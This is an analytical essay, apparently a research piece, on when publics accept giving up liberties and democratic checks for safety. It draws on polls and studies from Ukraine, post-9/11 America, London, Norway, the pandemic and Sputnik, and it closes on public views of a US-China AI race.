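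Millions of Ukrainians have fled or live under occupation, and the Warsaw research center OSW warns that wartime conditions distort polling and probably hide some of the country's divisions. But any reluctance to criticize the state should raise reported support for a strong leader, so it does not easily explain why respondents in the KIIS series moved toward favoring a democratic system.

### When a wish for a person becomes a wish for fewer checks

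Ukraine holds no national elections under martial law, and Ukrainians have accepted the loss of this major check. In a late 2025 KIIS survey reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Only 10% of Ukrainians believe elections are possible before ceasefire* (2026), 59% wanted to wait for a final peace agreement before holding elections. Another 23% would hold them after a ceasefire with security guarantees, up from 9% in March.

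Ukrainians did not intend the postponement of elections to be permanent. RBC-Ukraine's *Growing number of Ukrainians want political changes, poll reveals* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 88% wanted to replace at least part of the central government after the war, up from 73% three years earlier. People were willing to leave their leaders in office for the time being, even as more of them wanted to vote those leaders out later. Practical obstacles, such as soldiers being at the front and missile attacks on polling stations, can explain why people were willing to wait, even if they had no desire for a leader who is not subject to elections.

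Ukrainians were less patient about other limits. In January 2026, KIIS found that 36% thought the country had as much democracy as it should under martial law, 35% thought it had too little, and 6% thought it had too much. *35% of Ukrainians believe that there is not enough democracy in country* reports that the most common reason among those who wanted more was restrictions on speech and on criticizing the authorities, cited by 19%, while only 1% mentioned the absence of elections. Many people seem to accept suspending checks that the war makes impractical but resent losing those they could still use.

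Trust in the leader also affects whether people notice that checks are missing. In a mid-2025 KIIS poll (Euromaidan Press, *Half of Ukrainians believe country moving towards democracy, 41%*, 2025), 76% of Zelenskyy's supporters thought Ukraine was becoming more democratic, while 82% of his critics, living under the same laws, thought it was becoming more authoritarian. People may also trust Zelenskyy because they approve of the country's direction, so the poll can't show which came first. But supporters who see no loss of democracy have little reason to object when a leader they trust takes more power.

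People who want a dominant leader are therefore most likely to want fewer checks too when they trust that leader and believe that parliament, courts or critics are hindering the fight. They are less likely to want this when the enemy is itself an autocracy, or when they expect to get their checks back. Ukrainians could tie the return of elections to the end of a war, but an AI race has no obvious equivalent of a peace agreement, so people who agreed to suspend checks until it was over might not know when to ask for them back.

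## Trading liberties for safety

Ukrainians who accept a war without elections but resent limits on criticizing the government seem to judge each restriction separately. Researchers usually describe such a judgment as a trade, in which people give up some freedom and expect some safety in return. In the simplest version, a person accepts a restriction when

chance of harm × size of harm × share of harm prevented > value of the liberty lost

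All four terms are the person's own estimates, which may be far from the true values. Fear raises the estimated harm. Trust in the government raises the share of that harm the person expects a measure to prevent, because they think the authorities will use it well.

Suppose a government wants to read private messages to catch terrorists. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance of a major attack in the next year, counts the harm as 1,000 points, and expects the program to prevent a fifth of that harm. The benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.20 = 20 points. Her privacy is worth 30 points to her, so she refuses. If an attack abroad doubles her estimate of the chance of an attack, the benefit rises to 40 points and she accepts. She would also accept if her estimate stayed at 10% but she thought the program was twice as effective.

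| Anna expects the program to prevent | Benefit if she thinks an attack is 10% likely | Benefit if she thinks an attack is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the harm | 5 (refuses) | 10 (refuses) |
| 20% of the harm | 20 (refuses) | 40 (accepts) |
| 40% of the harm | 40 (accepts) | 80 (accepts) |

Because the terms multiply, fear has less effect on people with little trust. Doubling the danger adds 40 points in the bottom row of the table but only 5 in the top row. In the top row, Anna would accept only if she thought an attack was more than 60% likely. Trust likewise has little effect on someone who sees no danger, since even a perfect program would have nothing to prevent.

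The model simplifies how people make this trade-off. Trust can also reduce the loss of liberty people expect from a measure, because those who trust officials don't expect them to abuse it. Some people see no trade-off, either because they think surveillance is useless or because they feel they have nothing to hide. The model also leaves out anger, which can make people want a harsh measure even if it prevents nothing.

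### Threat and trust after September 11

The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (Michigan State University, 2002) reports the first results. Although 84% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if that meant limiting constitutional protections.

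*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) reports that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but the effect depended on how much they trusted the government. People with little trust were unwilling to trade liberties for safety however threatened they felt, as one would expect from the top row of Anna's table.

The survey asked Americans to choose between liberty and security on a series of questions. The estimates suggest that people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would choose liberty about 70% of the time, compared with just under 50% for people who felt threatened and always trusted it. Worry about an attack on the country was more closely linked to these choices than worry about becoming a victim oneself.

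These are correlations, and people who care little about civil liberties may be quicker to trust a government that wants more power. In later interviews with some of the same people, those whose trust in government fell between the second and third rounds tended to become more protective of liberties, while changes in how threatened they felt made no clear difference. On its own, this is weak evidence that trust affects views on liberties, because only about 350 of the original respondents were left by the third round, in 2004. But public trust in government had fallen a long way, to about 30%, by late 2004, according to an Independent Institute review of Davis's later work. The reviewer concluded that people keep trading liberty for security only while they both feel threatened and trust the government.

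Many of the opinions were also easy to change. Interviewers asked people who supported detaining noncitizen suspects indefinitely to suppose that this could lock up innocent people for a very long time, and 42% moved toward liberty. They asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent further crimes, and 43% moved toward security. Views on racial profiling were firmer. About 70% of its opponents did not change their position when asked to suppose that some groups were more likely to commit crimes.

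### Three decades of a poll question

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether the average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53% said yes. Within a year, that share fell to 32%. Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) reports that 55% said yes a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, followed by a long decline. The last reading with this wording seems to be from August 2011, reported in Heimlich's *Ten Years After 9/11* (2011).

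Gallup and AP-NORC have asked similar questions. Gallup asks people whether to take any steps that prevent terrorism, even if they violate civil liberties, or only steps that do not violate them. AP-NORC asks whether it is sometimes necessary for the government to sacrifice some rights and freedoms to fight terrorism.

| Date | Average person must give up some liberties | Prevent terrorism even if it violates liberties (Gallup) | Sometimes necessary to sacrifice some rights (AP-NORC) |
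|---|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 53% | | |
| March 1996 | 32% | | |
| April 1997 | 32% | | |
| Fall 2001 | 55% | | |
| January 2002 | | 47% | |
| January 2007 | 40% | | |
| 2009 | 27% | | |
| Summer 2011 | 40% | 25% | 64% |
| 2015 | | 30% | 54% |
| August 2021 | | | 54% |

The figures from the 1990s leave out people who had no opinion, so they are a few points too high to compare directly with the later ones. The jump in 2001 was therefore, if anything, larger than it appears in the table.

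The wording of a poll question affects the results as much as the date does. Around the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of Americans were willing to give up liberties, depending on the question. People can say yes to AP-NORC's question if they can think of a single justified sacrifice, but to say yes to Gallup's they must accept violations of basic rights. The same people can even seem to change sides within one interview. In AP-NORC's 2011 poll, 54% chose rights and freedoms over protection from terrorists when they had to pick one, according to the radio station 710 KEEL.

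Changes within each series are more informative, and fear alone does not explain them. Gallup also asks people how worried they are that they or a relative will become a victim of terrorism. The share who were very or somewhat worried fell from 59% in early October 2001 to 35% by late November, then mostly stayed between 30% and 50% (Gallup, 2026). Worry was at 39% in December 2009 and 36% in August 2011, yet between those two years the share who thought people must give up liberties rose from 27% to 40%. One weakness of this comparison is that personal worry was the kind of threat that mattered less in Davis and Silver's survey.

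Party loyalty explains part of the pattern. Pew found that the decline between 2007 and 2009 was especially sharp among Republicans, after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. This fits the idea that people give up liberties only to a government they trust. But Obama was still president in 2011, when 69% of Republicans told AP-NORC that sacrificing rights was sometimes necessary. By 2021, under another Democratic president, only 46% of Republicans agreed, while AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* reports that Democrats had hardly changed, at 64%. Distrust of the other party's president can't explain both Republican figures.

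The value people place on liberty can also change. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting on ordinary people. Mueller and Stewart (2018), in *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy*, show that more Americans then said the government had gone too far in restricting liberties and intruding on privacy. The shift lasted about a year, until the Islamic State (ISIS) began seizing territory in Iraq and Syria and opinion returned to where it had been before Snowden.

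The Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed* notes that pollsters no longer update many of the questions they asked after the September 11 attacks. Answers to the questions they still ask suggest that Americans would now be less willing to trade liberties for safety. In August 2026, 55% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the government to protect citizens from terrorism, down from 88% in September 2001. The 2026 figure was 78% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats.

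People who have lost confidence in the government can still approve of a particular measure. In Change Research's *Voter Views on September 11, 25 Years Later* (2026), 65% of registered voters said that stricter airport screening had made the country safer, while only 17% said the same of the war in Iraq.

### Particular measures and other people's rights

General questions are a poor guide to what people will accept. When Davis and Silver described specific measures a few months after the September 11 attacks, the answers ranged from near-unanimous refusal to strong support:

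| Measure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Investigating nonviolent protesters | 92% opposed |
| Racial profiling | 82% opposed |
| Searching suspected terrorists without a warrant | 77% opposed |
| Monitoring phone calls and emails | 66% opposed |
| Detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely | 53% opposed |
| Introducing a national identity card | 54% in favor |
| Denying schoolteachers the right to criticize antiterrorism policy in class | 60% in favor |
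| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization | 71% in favor |

At almost the same time, 55% of Americans told Pew that the average person would have to give up some liberties. Many evidently accepted the principle but rejected most of the measures that would apply it. The same gap appeared twenty years later, in 2021, when 54% thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights but fewer than three in ten accepted warrantless government analysis of internet activity, according to AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021). Cameras in public places were more popular. *The clash between security and liberty in the US response to terror*, a review of American polls, rejects the claim that the public readily gives up civil liberties for security.

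People might find it easier to give up rights that other people use. Few respondents were schoolteachers or expected to join a terrorist organization, so limits on the rights of either group would have affected few of them. But a large majority opposed racial profiling, which also falls mainly on minorities, and most accepted an identity card that they would have to carry themselves.

Pew's January 2007 poll, described by the Center for American Progress, also had mixed results. Americans were more willing to restrict the speech of groups sympathetic to terrorists than to let the police search sympathizers' houses without a court order. Half would not extend freedom of speech to these groups, while 61% opposed such searches. A smaller share, 40%, thought the average person must give up some liberties.

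Support for religious freedom gives a clearer example of a double standard. In December 2015, shortly after terrorist attacks in Paris and in San Bernardino, California, eight in ten Americans said it was important that Christians be able to practice their religion freely, while about six in ten said the same of Muslims (AP-NORC's *Americans Evaluate the Balance between Security and Civil Liberties*).

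People who expect to lose the most from a security measure tend to resist it. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* reports that African Americans were much less willing than others to trade liberties for security, and the university's summary adds that people with little trust in local police were among the least willing. In the model, someone whom the police already stop more often will expect to lose more from a new police power and may also expect less protection from it.

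### London in 2005

Four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's public transport on July 7, 2005, while survey interviews were under way, so researchers could apply the unexpected-event design to views on liberties. In *Perceptions and attitudes following a terrorist shock*, Bozzoli and Müller (2011) found that the bombings changed how people judged their own risk, which strongly affected their willingness to trade liberties for security. Perceived risk and willingness to make this trade both stayed above their earlier levels until the survey ended.

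In *Wait and See?*, Mariaelisa Epifanio, Marco Giani and Ria Ivandic examined the timing using the British Social Attitudes Survey, whose interviews were under way when the bombs went off. Support for curbs on privacy and on procedural rights, such as the rights of suspects, hardly changed in the first week. It rose sharply in the following weeks, then settled above its pre-attack level.

Fear alone is hard to square with this delay. Britons' worry about terrorism typically rises within days of an attack, so if they were only recalculating the danger, their views on liberties should have changed just as fast. The paper describes the public as waiting to see, and suggests that media coverage may have changed people's minds. In the model, people would then have learned during those weeks which measures were available and how well they might work. The change may also reflect a second scare,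 because the later interviews came after July 21, when another group of bombers tried and failed to attack London's transport system.

Because of this delay, studies that compare answers from just before and just after an attack could miss most of the change in views on civil liberties. Many studies use this short window to limit the influence of other events. Studies with longer windows would capture the change, but their results would also reflect speeches, headlines and arrests.

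### Norway in 2011

On July 22, 2011, a Norwegian far-right extremist killed 77 people with a car bomb in Oslo and a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Few attacks in peacetime Europe have killed so large a share of a country's population. *After Oslo and Utøya* (Fimreite, Lango and colleagues, 2013) compares surveys from 2006 and August 2011, with some results from 2012, to test whether the attacks made Norwegians more supportive of antiterrorism measures.

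The attacks seem to have had the opposite effect. According to News in English, Norwegians became more skeptical of such measures, and the researchers thought the attacks had drawn attention to democratic values, including personal freedom. The Norwegian government's restrained response may have encouraged this.

Trust seems at first to make the result more puzzling. *Tillit i Norge etter 22. juli* (Steen-Johnsen, Enjolras and colleagues, 2018) reports that right after the attacks, Norwegians' trust rose in the authorities, in one another, and in people of other religions and nationalities. Trust returned to its original level over the following years. If trust makes people willing to trade liberties for safety, Norwegians should have been unusually willing in August 2011.

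But people can trust their government's intentions while doubting its competence. *The 22 July Terrorist Attacks in Norway*, which compares surveys from shortly before and after the attacks, finds that general support for the institutions responsible for security rose slightly, while confidence in their ability to prevent and cope with crises dropped markedly. In the model, only trust in competence raises the share of harm people expect a measure to prevent. Norwegians also thought more attacks were unlikely, perhaps because the killer had acted alone and was in custody. Because they perceived little danger and doubted the police, they had little to gain from giving up rights.

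The main comparison has a five-year gap, during which other things could have changed Norwegian opinion. Sissel Haugdal Jore of the University of Stavanger also described the opposite trend. She said in a Science Norway article a year after the July 2011 attacks that Norwegians were becoming more willing to let the authorities infringe on their rights in order to fight terrorism. Both accounts could be right if acceptance had grown slowly since the September 11 attacks and the July 2011 attacks interrupted that growth.

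### The pandemic

Terrorism involves both danger and an enemy, so studying it can't show whether people give up liberties because they want protection or because someone is attacking them. COVID-19 was a danger without an attacker. Pandemic restrictions also required people to give up their own liberties every day, whereas most antiterrorism measures affect other people or go unnoticed.

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 responses from representative surveys conducted in 15 countries, including China and the United States, from March 2020 into January 2021. Countries had few tools against the virus in the first year of the pandemic, as the American Economic Association's *Trading rights for health security during the pandemic* points out, so it was reasonable to think that restrictions were among the most effective measures available.

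About 80% of participants were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health, according to Econlife (2020), a blog that summarized an early version of the study. Only 5% of Chinese respondents were unwilling to sacrifice rights during a major crisis, compared with about four times that share of Americans. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to say so in a survey, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

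Worry about health increased this willingness. Alsan and colleagues used experiments and natural differences in exposure to the virus to estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in health worries closed 68% to 83% of the gap in willingness between the average American and the average Chinese citizen. Such an increase would make someone of average worry more worried than about five in six people. If the gap were 15 points, as it was for the share of people unwilling to sacrifice rights, opinion would move by 10 to 12 points.

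This evidence is stronger than most of the research on terrorism because it doesn't depend only on comparing worried people with calm ones. The answers also correlated with behavior, including demand for contact-tracing apps, donations and petitions. People who said they would give up privacy therefore weren't just trying to please an interviewer, although installing an app is a smaller sacrifice than obeying a curfew.

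In every country studied, people with less income or education and members of disadvantaged racial groups were less willing to sacrifice rights than better-off people. So were people who had lived under communist regimes. Lower exposure to the virus can't explain this, because poorer people were often more exposed. Losing a right may hurt these groups more. Someone who can work from home gives up less under a lockdown than someone who can't, and people who have lived in a police state have seen what officials can do with emergency powers.

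In an earlier version of their study, Alsan and colleagues found that exposure to health risks made people more willing to trade liberties for safety, but that the effect was smaller among disadvantaged groups. This resembles the finding that threat had little effect on Americans who distrusted their government, though the two results are only loosely comparable because the pandemic study grouped people by social position instead of trust.

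People's willingness to give up rights changed over the course of the pandemic and responded to new information, but it depended on perceived risk to about the same degree throughout. People didn't become numb to the danger or so used to restrictions that they stopped caring whether the danger justified them. If that holds generally, people should want their liberties back as their worry fades. The terrorism polls fit this only partly, since support for giving up liberties fell sharply in the year after the Oklahoma City bombing but stayed high for months after the London attacks.

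A government can lift a curfew once people are less worried, but if the public agreed to skip deliberation over AI values, it might be too late to deliberate by the time people had the patience for it.

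## Whether the demand starts with the public or with its leaders

After the London bombings of July 2005, Britons became worried within days, but their support for curbing rights took weeks to rise. During those weeks they heard a great deal from ministers and newspapers. Their support may therefore have depended less on their own fear than on what ministers and newspapers told them to do about it.

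Emergency measures may begin with a frightened public that presses its leaders to act, and leaders who hesitate risk losing office. They may also begin with leaders, who propose them while the opposition falls silent and the public goes along because it hears no reason to object. Either process can end with a strict new law that most people support in a poll, so majority support doesn't show where the demand began. The order of events is better evidence. If the demand starts with the public, people should ask for a measure before officials propose it, and leaders should find it hard to calm them. If it starts with leaders, support should follow the proposal and depend on whether well-known politicians oppose it.

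### When the opposition goes quiet

In 1989, Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro argued that rallies in support of a president depend on opposition politicians holding back criticism. Chowanietz (2007), in *Rallying Around the Flag?*, summarizes their reasoning. The government has most of the information in a crisis, so opposition politicians avoid criticizing it until they know more. People who are used to hearing criticism of the president suddenly hear none and conclude that the president must be doing well. If they are right, a rally should end once the criticism resumes.

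But opposition leaders' silence may be a result of the rally. Hetherington and Nelson think these leaders often hold back because they can see that the public supports the president. The political scientist Matthew Baum found that support from the opposition may be necessary for a rally but doesn't guarantee one.

Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) applies a similar argument to support for wars. Berinsky thinks most people don't follow a war closely enough to judge it for themselves, so they take their cues from politicians they trust. If so, the voters who follow politics most closely should be furthest apart when party leaders disagree, because they know best what their side thinks, and the gap should close when leaders agree. Berinsky found this pattern in polls from the Second World War. Well-informed supporters and opponents of Franklin Roosevelt disagreed about helping Britain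 before Pearl Harbor and came together once leaders of both parties backed the war.

The Iraq War is a harder case. Democratic leaders in Congress strongly opposed the Gulf War in 1991, while in 2003 most of them stayed silent or supported the invasion. Yet Mueller (2018) points out in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics* that Democratic and Republican voters were much further apart in 2003. Berinsky answers that people also take cues from politicians they dislike, so knowing that George W. Bush wanted the war was enough for Democratic voters to oppose it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because silence from opposition leaders could then lead to either unity or division among voters.

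Chowanietz studied 181 terrorist attacks since 1990 in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. A leading national newspaper reported 141 of them, and after 84% of those, it carried no criticism of the government from the main opposition parties for five days.

Opposition parties became more likely to criticize the government as attacks continued. They stayed quiet after all 36 reported attacks that were among the first three under a government, but after only 42 of the 60 that came sixth or later. Criticism was also more likely after attacks by separatists. It seemed less likely after attacks that killed at least three people, but there were only 14 of those, and the difference could be chance. Chowanietz published the analysis in 2011 and again stressed the size and frequency of attacks in a later book, *Bombs, Bullets, and Politicians*.

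These figures probably overstate how much parties unite, because Chowanietz counts silence as support, and a party may simply have nothing to say about a small attack. Before September 11, 2001, none of the U.S. attacks in the data led opposition leaders in Congress to support the president openly, not even the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

### Terror warnings

A terror warning is a government message about a threat and involves no attack. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) describes how Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, compared warnings reported between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's polls on Bush. Bush's approval rose by an average of nearly three points after a warning, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*.

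Willer predicted each of Bush's approval ratings from earlier ratings, the number of recent warnings, and major events such as the invasion of Iraq. Only warnings from the previous week made a clear difference, and Willer couldn't establish how long the effect lasted. Warnings also seemed to raise approval of Bush's handling of the economy, though Willer did not account for unemployment or growth.

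This kind of analysis can't show that the warnings caused the rise in approval, because officials chose when to issue them. If they issued warnings after a dip, some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Alarming events already in the news could also have raised approval without any warning.

Davis and Silver's study of the same president, over roughly the same period, disagrees with Willer's. It found that warnings made people more concerned about another attack but had no effect on presidential approval. This disagreement makes the three-point effect doubtful.

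Willer later avoided the timing problem with an experiment. In *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, Willer and Adams (2008) asked 1,282 Americans to rate the importance of news articles. About half also saw a report that Osama bin Laden was directing a plot to attack the United States that year. Those who read it cared more about homeland security, but overall it did not change their choice between John McCain and Barack Obama.

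Political moderates, about 40% of the sample, became less favorable to McCain, who shared most of Bush's views on terrorism. Subgroup results like this are often due to chance, but this one fits a change Davis and Silver saw in Michigan. The people there who worried most about terrorism tended to support Bush soon after September 11 but to oppose him by the spring of 2004.

Obama's approval did not rise after a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. Elizabeth Zechmeister, quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist threats unlikely to boost Obama's approval rating, VU professor finds* (2010), thought the Democrats' weaker reputation on national security canceled out Obama's advantage as the incumbent. Leaders therefore can't count on a warning to make them popular, and an unpopular government that issues one may only remind people of its failures.

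### Fears that leaders could not create or calm

Mueller argues that on issues people care about, fear mostly starts with the public and politicians respond to it. Practically no Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem the day before the September 11 attacks, but 46% did the day after, without needing a politician to tell them it was important.

The campaign for the Iraq War shows how little persuasion can achieve. Support for invading Iraq jumped to nearly 75% after September 11, before the Bush administration had made its case. It then fell back, even though Bush had named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil". After a concentrated campaign began in the late summer of 2002, support stayed within four points of 55%, its level when Bush took office, until the war was about to begin. The one exception came around the time of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to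 the United Nations in February 2003, when support reached 63%.

Agreement between the parties doesn't guarantee public support either. In 2013, congressional leaders of both parties backed Obama's plan to bomb Syria over its use of chemical weapons, but most Americans opposed it. Leaders also find it hard to reduce fear. Obama often told his staff that terrorism killed fewer Americans than falls in bathtubs, but his advisers tried to stop him from making such comparisons in public because he might seem insensitive.

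Steady poll numbers don't prove that a campaign had no effect. Mueller acknowledges that support for invading Iraq might have fallen without the campaign for it. The first President Bush did shape opinion in August 1990. Americans seemed unsure what to think of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait until he announced that he was sending troops to Saudi Arabia.

Mueller compares politicians to shopkeepers who put ideas on a shelf for the public to take or ignore. Leaders still have a lot of influence in this comparison, since people can only choose from what is on the shelf. The fear can therefore start with the public even when the measure comes from the government. Someone who is afraid of terrorism, for example, rarely has a view on wiretap rules until an official proposes changing them.

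### Whether a common enemy unites the parties

If support for emergency measures depends on the opposition staying quiet, it matters whether a foreign threat still makes American politicians set aside their differences. Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested this in three ways.

In one test, Myrick trained a computer to guess the party of speakers in Congress from the words they used about a foreign country, which is harder when the parties talk alike. In the past, the parties sounded somewhat more alike when the United States was in a crisis with that country. That pattern has disappeared, and in recent decades they may even have sounded less alike during crises.

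Another test used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. During security crises, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of this effect had disappeared, and the rest could have been due to chance. An approaching election changed the gap more than a crisis did.

Myrick also ran an experiment about China with 2,500 Americans in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing, and the others read a summary of real intelligence findings about China's military, spying and ability to attack power grids. Myrick attributed these findings either to nonpartisan experts or to President Trump's administration.

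Democrats and Republicans differed less in how threatening they found China after reading findings that came from experts. When the same findings came from Trump, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, so the gap was twice as large as among people who had read nothing. The gap over using military force against China also roughly doubled, growing by about nine percentage points. Neither version made people like the other party noticeably more.

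In September 2023, other researchers repeated the experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a version of the message attributed to President Biden. This time, support for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange with China, rose in both parties whoever delivered the message. The researchers think this is because both parties had by then come to see China as a threat. People's dislike of the other party again did not change.

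Americans can therefore agree on an enemy without trusting each other more. Neither experiment measured support for giving the president more power or for having Congress debate less. People who distrust the other party might refuse to let its leader act without restrictions.

### How a problem becomes an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how leaders can turn a problem into an emergency. According to their securitization theory, a speaker with some authority declares that something people value, such as the nation, may not survive, and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can break rules that would normally apply, for example to rule by decree, keep plans secret or skip a vote. Buzan and his co-authors call the declaration a securitizing move, which is only an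 attempt until the audience accepts it. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real.

The theory is vague about what counts as acceptance. The book requires only that the claim win enough support to make emergency measures possible, and doesn't specify whose. Paul Roe, another security scholar, later distinguished formal support, such as a vote in parliament, from moral support among the public, and a leader can have one without the other.

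People can accept that a threat exists and still reject the emergency procedure. At the start of the war with Iran in 2026, most Americans saw Iran as a real threat but wanted Congress to approve any further military action. Silence is even weaker evidence of acceptance than belief in the threat, because people may not know what the government is doing. Good evidence of acceptance would show that the same people, after hearing what they would lose, agree both that the country's survival is at stake and that the usual procedure should not apply.

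Leaders can also choose not to declare an emergency. After the July 2011 attacks in Norway, Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg called for more democracy and openness, and Norwegians became more skeptical of antiterrorism measures. Sinkkonen (2016), in *Can Political Leaders Make a Difference*, notes that the Norwegian government still gained some support, unlike the Spanish government in 2004. Norwegians might have reacted the same way to a different speech, since the killer was already in custody.

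### The USA PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act gave American investigators broader powers to search homes, tap phones and obtain business records. President Bush signed it 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The table lists the main steps alongside Gallup's figures, from *Terrorism United States*, for the share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism.

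| Date in 2001 | In Washington | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Attacks | 58% |
| September 19 | The Justice Department sends Congress a draft | |
| September 21–22 | | 49% |
| October 5–6 | | 59% |
| October 11–14 | The Senate (96–1) and House (337–79) pass early versions | 51% |
| October 19–21 | | 43% |
| October 24–26 | The House (357–66) and Senate (98–1) pass the final bill, and Bush signs it | |
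| November 2–4 | | 39% |
| November 26–27 | | 35% |

The fear came before the draft, as Mueller would expect. But officials wrote the draft in about a week, too quickly for any public campaign to have asked for its contents. They already had many of the ideas. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the Clinton administration had asked for broader wiretap powers, and Congress had refused most of them.

In Pew's polling that fall, the majority who said people would have to give up some liberties were agreeing with a principle, not asking for a law. Davis and Silver began asking about particular measures only in November, after Bush had signed the act, and most of their respondents opposed monitoring phone calls and emails. Their question about monitoring was broader than the act's provisions, but the answers don't suggest that the public had been demanding more surveillance. A narrow majority favored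 a national identity card, which the act did not create.

Congress cut the debate short, though it did not suspend its rules entirely. Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted the bill passed within a week. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more limited version, but House leaders replaced it with a text that few members had time to read before they voted. Russ Feingold was the only senator to vote against the act. This fits Brody and Shapiro's account, since people heard almost no prominent politicians object. Members of Congress also had their own reasons to be afraid. In mid-October, a letter containing anthrax reached a Senate office, and staff had to leave the building.

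As a safeguard, Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. By then, worry had been below its peak for four years. Even so, in March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. It renewed those two several more times. In June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's revelations, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The last temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020. Other powers, such as searching a home and telling the owner later, never had an end date.

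Mueller could reply that the law lasted because the public stayed afraid. In April 2000, 24% of Americans were worried about becoming victims of terrorism, and after September 11 the figure rarely fell below 30%. In late 2013, more than 70% still expected another attack with many deaths. But lasting worry can't explain why the business records provision lapsed while the power to conduct secret searches survived. The difference was that Congress had made the search power permanent and the records provision temporary. To end a permanent power, legislators have to vote against it and risk the blame for the next attack, while a temporary one can end because they fail to agree on renewing it.

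### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The launch killed nobody, but it suggested that the Soviets were ahead of the United States in a technology with obvious military uses. Americans often remember the launch as a moment of national panic.

The social psychologist Donald Michael compared that memory with the surveys at a seminar in 1958 and in a 1960 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The seminar record, International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), describes how two newspapers covered the satellite on the morning after the launch. The New York Times gave it a rare three-row headline, and the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short article on page three. Michael thought most Americans' reaction was closer to the Milwaukee paper's.

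| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the US had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the US to make the next great advance |
| Minneapolis Star and Tribune, in Minnesota | 65% thought the US could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one |
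| Sidney Hollander Associates, in Baltimore | 54% had no idea how the Soviets had done it |

Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials relied on newspapers and commentators, and assumed that the public was as alarmed as the headlines suggested. Many politicians and commentators also used the launch to repeat old complaints about the administration and the military.

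Not everyone at the time agreed. Less than two weeks after the launch, the US Information Agency, which monitored opinion abroad, described "near-hysteria" in the United States in a document that NASA has reproduced. But the agency's analysis was informal, and if it relied on the press, it repeated the mistake Michael described. The surveys were limited too, since several covered only one or two cities or a single state. The pollster Samuel Lubell also sensed that people in New Jersey were more uneasy than they let on.

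The president's circle was not panicking either. Four days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told President Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn", according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. Sputnik had flown over other countries without drawing protests, which helped establish that satellites could do so. That precedent would be useful for American spy satellites. The pressure for a large response came more from Congress, the press and parts of the military.

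That pressure was enough to change policy. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on satellites and missiles in November 1957. Congress created NASA in July 1958 and approved large-scale federal aid for science and language education that September. Both laws went through months of hearings and debate, whereas the PATRIOT Act took five weeks from draft to signature. Politicians made the race a national priority without a frightened public and without suspending ordinary procedure.

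The public's calm partly reflected how little people knew. Only about 17% of people in Baltimore had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and months of press coverage barely changed that. The Minnesotans who expected an American satellite within 30 days were also wrong. The first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December, and the United States did not put a satellite in orbit until January 31, 1958.

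## What the public wants when AI is described as a race

After Sputnik, most Americans thought their country was level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Americans today are less confident about AI. In June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing it and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. Another 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% were not sure. Respondents in 11 of 15 countries thought China had overtaken the United States, according to Futurism's description of a poll by the British firm Public First.

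In Pew's results, the groups most convinced that China is ahead in AI are not the ones that care most about overtaking it. This is evidence against the idea that believing a rival is ahead makes people want to race.

| Group | China is ahead in AI | Extremely or very important for the US to lead |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 43% |
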